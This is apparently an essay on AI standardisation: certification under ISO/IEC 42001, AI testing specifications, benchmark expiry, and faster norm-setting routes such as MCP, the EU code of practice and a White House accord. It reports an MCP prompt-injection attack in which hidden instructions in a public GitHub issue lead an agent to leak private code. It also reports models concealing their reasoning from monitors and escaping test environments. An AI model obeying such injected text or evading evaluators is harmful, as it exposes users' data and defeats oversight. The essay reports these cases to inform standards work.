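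The dated parts of 42001 are mostly its examples. Its guidance says that the task should determine how a company measures performance, and it lists classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction, but not writing text, which is what a chatbot does. It names data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as AI-specific security threats, but not prompt injection. Both lists are open-ended, so a company can add what is missing, but an inexperienced company that relied on the examples would overlook some of the main risks of a current model.

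ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. In the dispute over whether Europe should use the standard for the AI Act, critics objected that its concept of risk means risk to the organisation. That objection is incomplete but still has some force, because the organisation sets its own objectives and decides which consequences for individuals and societies it will accept.

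### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate under 42001 shows that an organisation has a documented, audited process for dealing with AI risks. It does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The same work finds only one provision specific to AI agents, which treats a system's degree of autonomy as a factor to consider.

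The gap is clearest in the rules on testing. Under the control on verification and validation, the organisation defines its own tests and the criteria for using them. The guidance suggests setting acceptable error rates and conditions for release, but gives no figures. If a system fails, the organisation should reconsider its intended use or manage the deficiencies.

Suppose two companies sell chatbots. One allows its chatbot to give harmful answers to up to one in 1,000 risky prompts, and the other allows up to one in 100,000. Both document their limits, test against them and get management's approval. Both could be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, although the first company's limit is 100 times the second's. An auditor might challenge the first company's reasoning, but the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers.

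Certificates typically last three years, with annual audits in between, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). At 2025's pace, one developer would make about 17 significant releases in that time. Covering so many releases would be a flaw in a certificate that buyers took as a judgement on the model, but not in one about the company's process.

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) bars certifiers from giving AI management advice to the companies they certify or carrying out those companies' internal audits. The standard also refers anyone who wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product to separate standards. These rules make the certificate more trustworthy evidence about the organisation, but they don't widen what it covers.

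*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes to fill the gap for AI in physical machines by adding a separate technical diagnosis to each audit finding, leaving the original finding unchanged. The paper applies the method retrospectively to a Cruise robotaxi incident, which can illustrate the extra information but can't show that anyone would have acted on it in time. The idea is still sensible because it keeps the lasting process standard and adds evidence about the system, although that evidence still needs a test method.

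### Methods for testing models

ISO and IEC are writing their testing methods as the 42119 series. All three parts in the table are technical specifications.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. A tester starts from the risks, then picks suitable tests of the data, the model or the whole system. *Part 7* (2025) covers planning, running and reporting a red-teaming exercise.

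Singapore proposed part 8, which covers systems that generate text from written prompts. EnterpriseSG, a Singaporean government agency, presented it as the first international standard of its kind in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), before SC 42 discussed it in April 2026. A draft of part 2 had already listed part 8 in May 2025. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* records that a working group has prepared a draft.

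| Document | Scope | Latest recorded status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Vote closed and publication began in August 2025 | Specific guidance for generative text systems |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming for all types of AI system | Registered 15 April 2025, still an approved work item | Its scope mentions no set of attacks or pass mark |
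| TS 42119-8 | Quality and safety of systems that generate text from prompts | Working group has a draft | Numbers, such as how many prompts to use |
| NIST testing outline | A framework for choosing and running evaluations | No full draft by the end of July 2026 | Specific methods |

DIN lists part 7 at the same stage as when the project began. If that listing is current, one developer has had time for about nine significant releases since April 2025 without part 7 reaching a new stage. In February 2026 Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for Singapore's government, told the panel that she hoped ISO would accept the work on benchmarking and red-teaming methods within a year, according to Digital Watch's transcript. A technical specification needs an eight-week vote on its finished text, so the vote on part 8 would have to open by late December 2026 for that to happen.

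Part 8 is the most specific of the four documents, and even there the proposal promises a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" with no minimum number of prompts. The omission matters a great deal. Suppose a laboratory tries *n* independent prompts, drawn at random from those the system will meet, and sees no failures. The highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is given by:

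(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 100 prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. With 1,000 prompts, that limit falls to 0.3%. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the specification and report no failures, even though one test was ten times as informative as the other. The real uncertainty is larger, because these limits assume that prompts are drawn at random, and attackers choose theirs.

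Requiring laboratories to report the plausible failure rate would work better than setting a fixed minimum amount of testing, since a system that suggests recipes needs less testing than one that gives medical advice. The reporting requirement would suit both systems and wouldn't go out of date. Similarly, Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, who was on the same panel as Lee, wants benchmarks to estimate how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions, and users to decide whether that likelihood is acceptable.

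NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly to standardise specific methods, so its outline puts them in an appendix that it expects to be incomplete. The body would help organisations turn their objectives into things they can measure, and would warn them about the limits of the results. If a company tests only the model to find out whether its AI system is secure, for example, it learns nothing about the surrounding servers and software. NIST also doubts that testing can ever fully settle some heavily debated questions, such as those about ethical behaviour.

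More detailed guidance is appearing outside the standards process. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) set out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, but the organisation still chooses the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a draft on benchmarks for language models and says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

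NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red teaming, the interpretation of results or tests of AI agents. Testing agents involves further questions, such as how to set up the sandbox (an isolated computer environment) in which they run. Methods written for a chatbot may not work for a system that takes actions, so test methods can also go out of date, although more slowly than individual tests.

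### How quickly specific tests expire

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly a specific test can go out of date. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had revised the tier in between, so the two scores may not cover exactly the same problems, but the revision is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

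The test stopped being useful 14 months after its launch. If SC 42 had started a standard based on it on launch day and kept to ISO's old 18-month track, it would have published the standard in January 2027, when the test had already been out of date for four months.

The Remote Labor Index has lasted better. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported a best result of 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026 the best score had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same results, so the test still distinguishes well between leading models.

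A threshold based on the index would have gone out of date much faster than the index itself. If a rule in October 2025 had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 10%, it would have covered no models at first but at least three a year later. A rule meant for exceptional models would then have applied to ordinary frontier models, which its drafters may or may not have wanted.

Both benchmarks measure ability, and tests of behaviour need not go out of date in the same way. A car's brake test stays useful even when every new car passes, because it keeps bad brakes off the road. A test of whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime could likewise serve as a minimum standard long after the best models had scored 100%. A regulator may not need the test to rank those models, which it could no longer do.

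Once a behaviour test's questions are public, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may learn the expected answers without behaving any better elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret helps. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme, launched in August 2026, that tests models on data developers can't see. The programme starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it hasn't yet shown that secret testing works for refusals or deception. Secret questions also make a result harder to dispute, because the developer can't check whether a question was unfair.

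Changes in the models can weaken a test procedure even if nobody has seen the questions. Evaluators often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to see why it acted as it did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A standard that told evaluators to read the reasoning and report anything suspicious could therefore become less informative with each new generation of models, even if evaluators followed it exactly.

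### A red-teaming standard in two parts

One response is to divide a standard into a stable core, which changes only through the normal process, and an annex of current tests, which a smaller group updates. NIST's outline already separates the framework from the methods. But NIST does not expect to maintain the document after handing it over, and an annex in an ISO/IEC document would change no faster than the rest of it.

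This invented design shows what a quarterly update would involve. The core covers how to plan an exercise, who may carry it out, how to record attacks and how to report uncertainty. The annex, a separate document, lists the attacks that every exercise must include. The core refers to the annex without a date. Under ISO/IEC's usual wording, an undated reference means the latest edition, so a new annex would apply without a vote on the core.

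SC 42 appoints a maintenance group of 12 named people for two years, with three each from AI developers, government institutes, independent laboratories, and civil society. The members publish the names of their employers and clients. Each update follows a 13-week timetable.

| Weeks | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Try proposed attacks on models from at least two developers | Two independent laboratories report the results |
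| 5–8 | Public comment | Anyone can object |
| 9–10 | Answer each objection in writing, then vote | Nine of the 12 members must agree |
| 11–12 | National review | The update goes ahead unless more than a quarter of SC 42's participating members object |
| 13 | Publication | The group's secretary |

The national bodies therefore give final approval, by not objecting. With 45 participating members, 12 objections would stop an update and send it to an ordinary eight-week vote. No single kind of organisation could pass an update alone. Nine votes are enough to pass one, so three members acting together could not block it.

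Any developer, national body or organisation representing affected people could appeal within 30 days of publication on the grounds that the group ignored a serious objection, that a test doesn't measure what it is meant to, or that the change belonged in the core. Three people with no stake in the outcome would have another 30 days to decide, and could inspect any secret prompts. During the appeal, laboratories would still run the disputed test and report the result, but nobody could refuse a certificate because of that result. The losing side could then use the normal ISO/IEC appeals process.

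The hardest problem with this design is that new attacks can change how strict the pass mark is, even if the number stays the same. Suppose a regulator allows at most 1% of the listed attacks to succeed. Eight of 1,000 succeed against a model, or 0.8%, so it passes. The group then replaces 200 old attacks that no longer work on any model with 200 better ones. Thirty of the new attacks succeed against the same model, as do the original eight, so its rate rises to 3.8% and it fails, though its behaviour hasn't changed.

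That may be the right result, since the model was always vulnerable to those attacks. But the group has made a decision about acceptable risk that the regulator thought only it could make. The group should therefore publish how many already tested models would go from passing to failing. If more than a third would, the national bodies should hold an ordinary vote on the new set before certificates depend on it. This would delay the most important updates, because powerful new attacks are the ones that many models fail. Laboratories could still publish results for the new attacks from the first day, so buyers would at least know about the weakness during the vote.

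A quarterly annex would still lag behind the models, because at 2025's pace the three developers counted earlier would together make about four significant releases every 13 weeks. The work would also fall unevenly on reviewers. Each update would have to be short enough to check in 20 hours, which is what a volunteer with five hours a week has in a four-week comment period.

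## Do norms written outside consensus bodies win acceptance?

Companies and governments already write norms for AI much faster than a formal committee could update even an annex of tests. Five of these norms, or close precedents for them, differ considerably in how long they took, who could take part, who decided, who adopted the result and what objectors could do.

### The Model Context Protocol

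A language model can't read a company's calendar or search its files unless someone writes software to connect them. Before late 2024, developers often wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI product and a data source. Connecting 10 products to 50 sources this way could take 500 connectors. If they all use one shared protocol, developers add it once to each product and each source, for a total of 60 implementations.

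Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024 to connect AI products to tools. A program called a server lists its tools with a written description of each. The AI product passes the descriptions to its model, the model picks a tool, and the server runs it and returns the result.

Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced support for the Model Context Protocol on 26 March 2025, 121 days after Anthropic released it. Google DeepMind followed in April, and in May Microsoft announced that it would build the protocol into Windows. An ISO/IEC committee would have spent 12 of the roughly 17 weeks before OpenAI's announcement voting on whether to start a project.

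The rivals gave up very little by supporting MCP. Their products gained access to servers that other people had already written, and no rival had to change how its models behaved or turn away business. MCP became a de facto standard for much the same reason that robots.txt did.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anthropic founded the new body with OpenAI and the payments company Block. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with the protocol. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the download figure greatly overstates the number of users.

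The transfer changed who owns MCP more than who controls it. The foundation's board, where paying members have seats, handles the budget, while the protocol's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Anyone can propose a change in public, but a maintainer has to sponsor it, and a small group of core maintainers decides whether to accept it. The lead maintainers can veto that decision. At the time of the transfer, they were the two engineers who had created MCP at Anthropic. Maintainers act as individuals, as ISO/IEC experts do, but unlike in ISO/IEC, national bodies don't vote on their work afterwards.

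Four versions of MCP came out in just over a year, dated 5 November 2024 (shortly before the public launch), 26 March 2025, 18 June 2025 and 25 November 2025. The gaps between them were 141, 84 and 160 days. This pace was slower than one leading developer's releases in 2025 but far quicker than any revision of an ISO/IEC standard.

Some of the revisions repaired faults that a slower review might have caught. The first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting and what they were allowed to do. The March version added one, based on OAuth, the IETF's framework for letting one service act for a user on another. But it gave each MCP server the job of issuing permissions as well as checking them, which suited few large organisations because they already had separate systems for issuing permissions. The June version separated the two jobs. It also required clients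 to state which server a permission was for, a technique the IETF had published in 2020, so that a malicious server couldn't reuse the permission elsewhere. The fast protocol therefore got some of its security from a slow consensus body, and would have been safer if it had used more of that body's work from the start.

Other problems are harder to blame on haste. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user may never see. The next month it demonstrated an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server. The attacker posts a message containing hidden instructions in a public software project. When a user asks an agent to look through the project's messages, the instructions make the agent copy material from the user's private projects into the public one. Every component works as designed,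 but the attack succeeds because the model cannot separate instructions from data. No standards body has a general solution to that problem. A committee might still have delayed publication until it had one, protecting users from this attack but leaving them without the protocol.

Formal bodies have started work on agents, mostly on issues related to MCP. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites. Engineers have also posted many individual drafts on how agents communicate, but these drafts have no formal standing unless a group adopts them. At W3C, one community group is discussing agent protocols and another is developing WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to identify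 agents and control what they may do. These projects could add security and wider review, but the people working on them have to design around MCP, which thousands of developers already use.

### HTML and the browser makers

W3C has already lost control of a standard to the companies that implemented it. Around 2000, W3C wanted to replace HTML, the format of web pages, with XHTML, which had stricter rules. If a page broke those rules, for instance by leaving out a closing tag, a browser that applied them fully would show an error message instead of the page. Browsers had always tried to correct such errors, and a large share of existing pages depended on those corrections. W3C's planned second version of XHTML also dropped compatibility with older pages.

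At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML so that pages could work more like applications. Most participants in a straw poll opposed this. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera announced their own group, the WHATWG. Among other things, it specified exactly how browsers should recover from errors, so that a faulty page would look the same in all of them.

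W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, acknowledged in 2006 that the attempt to move everyone to XHTML's stricter syntax at once had not worked. W3C started a new HTML group the next year, adopted the WHATWG's text as its starting point, and announced in 2009 that it would stop work on XHTML 2.

The two organisations then disagreed about whether a standard should ever be finished. In 2011 the WHATWG dropped version numbers in favour of a "living standard" that its editors change whenever a correction or new feature is ready. W3C wanted fixed, numbered versions, and published HTML5 as a Recommendation in October 2014. For several years HTML had two official texts with small differences between them, and browser makers mostly followed the WHATWG's.

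In May 2019 W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version of the HTML standard. The WHATWG maintains the text, and a W3C group raises concerns and reviews periodic snapshots, which W3C can endorse. W3C endorsed the first snapshot in January 2021.

Slowness, the usual explanation for W3C's loss to the WHATWG, is only partly right. W3C's larger mistake was agreeing on a format that browser makers had little reason to build and that was of little use without browsers. Quicker votes would not have fixed that. The WHATWG's work was also slow. It began in 2004, and HTML5 did not become a finished Recommendation until ten years later.

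The living standard can be corrected without a new round of international votes, so it avoids the problem that makes ISO/IEC's adoption process unsuitable for documents that change often. As a safeguard, the WHATWG instead normally requires support from at least two browser makers, no strong objection from the others, and tests that show whether a browser follows the new text. Anyone can raise a problem in public, and disputes go to a steering group with one representative each from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

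A disability group can therefore argue against a change but can't block it, whereas a browser maker can usually block one. Since 2020 Microsoft's browser has used the same engine as Google's, so only three major browser engines remain. Requiring two implementers is a good check on whether a feature works, but it would be poor evidence that a rule about acceptable risk is strict enough, since two AI companies might both find a weak rule easy to implement.

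### The EU code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with that kind of rule. The AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to help get a code written by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for these models began. Work started with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, who chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, wrote the text.

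| Date | Stage | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting | 0 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 45 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 80 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 162 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | 283 |

The code was 69 days late, but it took 283 days, less than a quarter of the time between the Commission's request for European AI standards and the citation of EN 18286. At 2025's pace, one developer would make about four significant releases in 283 days.

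The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies to developers of the most capable models, who have to write a safety framework, assess their models for serious risks and report serious incidents.

More than 1,000 people and organisations contributed, several times the membership of JTC 21, but they didn't all have the same access. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may "support" the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could send written comments and vote online for the questions they wanted answered at large meetings.

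Developers know things about their models that the chairs needed to learn, so some separate meetings were reasonable. The short comment periods are harder to defend. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft. The second comment period was longer but ran over Christmas and the New Year.

The chairs also made choices about values without a vote. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and the final code requires developers to assess four named risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers still have to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Civil-society groups objected to the change, but they had no right of appeal, and the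 chairs, unlike an ISO/IEC committee, did not have to try to resolve sustained opposition.

More than two dozen companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

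This legal backing probably explains much of the adoption. The Commission told companies that signing would reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty, and that its officials would focus on whether signatories followed the code. Not signing also carried risks.

Even so, signing the code gives a developer no presumption of conformity, so a regulator can treat adherence as good evidence and still find that the company broke the law. The Act lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard gives that presumption. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate in August 2025, but no national standards bodies had voted on it, and its drafters had not followed the process that EU law requires for harmonised standards.

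### Company frameworks

The idea for the safety framework that each signatory has to write came from the companies. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within nine months. How quickly a company can produce one depends only on how quickly its managers can agree.

The companies also began comparing practices. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, which announced the industry body's launch in 2023, lists identifying best practices and enabling standardised evaluations among the body's aims. The Forum's *Our purpose* describes plans for an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide its priorities. Such advice can improve a report, but the member companies still run the Forum. Its technical reports on subjects such as thresholds and safeguards have spread methods between companies and into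 comments to NIST, but members don't have to use them.

Anthropic's policy shows how easily a company can change its commitments. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one, and it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

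The argument may be right, and the new version also added regular public risk reports and some outside review. But the company's leadership made the decision, under a procedure in which its board approves changes. Any customer, government or rival that had relied on the original promise had no vote and no way to appeal. By contrast, SC 42 would need approval from participating countries to remove an important requirement from a standard.

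Laws are starting to slightly limit companies' freedom to change their own safety frameworks. Signatories to the EU code's safety chapter must send the AI Office each update to their frameworks. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can see that a company has lowered a standard and read its reasons, but they can't make the company keep the old one.

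### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, probably took about a week to write. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

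President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes two pages, one of them for signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
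- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems
- an external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, which helps explain the hurry.

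The government attached no penalties to the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as expecting the companies to police each other. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation, though its text leaves room for later laws.

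A government task force has since taken charge of implementing the accord. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord. At the meeting, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new rules.

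On 3 December the task force and the six companies set dates for the commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments in full.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
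| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

The companies themselves seem to be writing the minimum standards. The White House calls them "minimum internal standards" in a statement reported by Reuters and carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the accord, the signatories also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could agree on a shared minimum, or each could write its own. The White House does not appear to have announced a drafting group, a public comment period, an appeals process or a duty to publish the result. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might eventually take over the work, but it isn't due to launch until around the deadline.

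The schedule left 59 days between the December meeting and the deadline for the minimum standards, less than one typical release interval. That speed puts the steps out of order. Each company should hire its auditor a month before the standards for the audit are due, and its board committee should review compliance by the day those standards are due. The schedule sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline without a completed outside audit.

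Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore assess controls it helped to design, or agree to leave the worst risks out of scope. Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these rules. The signatories could quickly add some of them by copying the independence rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

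Opinions of the accord depend partly on what people think the alternative was. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path to self-regulation, but one with open questions. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability and regulation, along with an end to the race between developers, can reduce the risks. But Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had made the principles in an earlier House report obsolete. If so, Congress, like the standards bodies, has trouble keeping pace with AI.

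A voluntary arrangement can offer very little transparency, as a separate White House framework shows. The framework covers government access to leading models before release, under a June executive order, and the administration kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it. The accord is public, so outsiders can check what the companies promised, though not yet whether they will follow through.

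### Which routes won adoption and legitimacy

In the table, "objector" means someone with no seat among those who decide, such as a consumer group.

| Route | Time taken | Who could take part | Who decided | Who adopted it | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Four months from release to OpenAI's support | Anyone, in public | Anthropic's engineers, later a small group of maintainers | Most leading developers | File a proposal or build a rival protocol |
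| HTML living standard | 15 years from the split to the agreement with W3C | Anyone, in public | Editors, with support from browser makers | All major browsers, then W3C | Raise an issue and take it to the steering group |
| EU code of practice | Nine months | More than 1,000 participants, with unequal access | 13 chairs, then the Commission and member states | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Comment on drafts |
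| Company framework | As long as managers need | Mostly the company's staff | The company's leadership | The company itself | Complain publicly |
| White House accord | About a week, then four months to the minimum standards | Invited executives and officials | The signatories | Six companies, on paper | Complain publicly |

MCP and HTML have the strongest claims to adoption because people use them every day. Adopters of both gained directly, since using a different protocol or format would have cut them off from other people's work. Company frameworks are common among leading developers, but they differ so much that having one is more a shared habit than a shared norm. Six signatures on the accord show willingness, but evidence of adoption would be a company acting on an auditor's report it disliked.

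Legitimacy is harder to rank. None of the five would fully meet the American test of openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. The HTML standard comes nearest on openness and has a working appeals route, but four companies dominate it. MCP is open to proposals, but one company largely controlled it for its first year. That matters less for a data format than it would for a rule about fairness, although people whose private files leak through an agent never chose the protocol. An elected president's support gives the accord some political authority, but the companies it is supposed to restrain wrote its terms.

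HTML has gained both adoption and a fair amount of legitimacy, but only after 15 years and a settlement with the consensus body it had displaced. Among norms for how companies manage dangerous models, the EU code has come closest to achieving both, and it took nine months. An elected legislature asked for it, the public could see the drafts, most of the main developers signed, and regulators use it. Its weaknesses are unequal access and the lack of any formal answer to objections.

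The drafters could fix both problems without making the code slow to produce. The Commission expects to review it at least every two years. For the next version, they could add two weeks to each of three comment periods, open the workshops to other groups and publish a written answer to every main objection. The longer comment periods would add six weeks. Answering the objections would take longer, but even another two months would keep the total to about a year.
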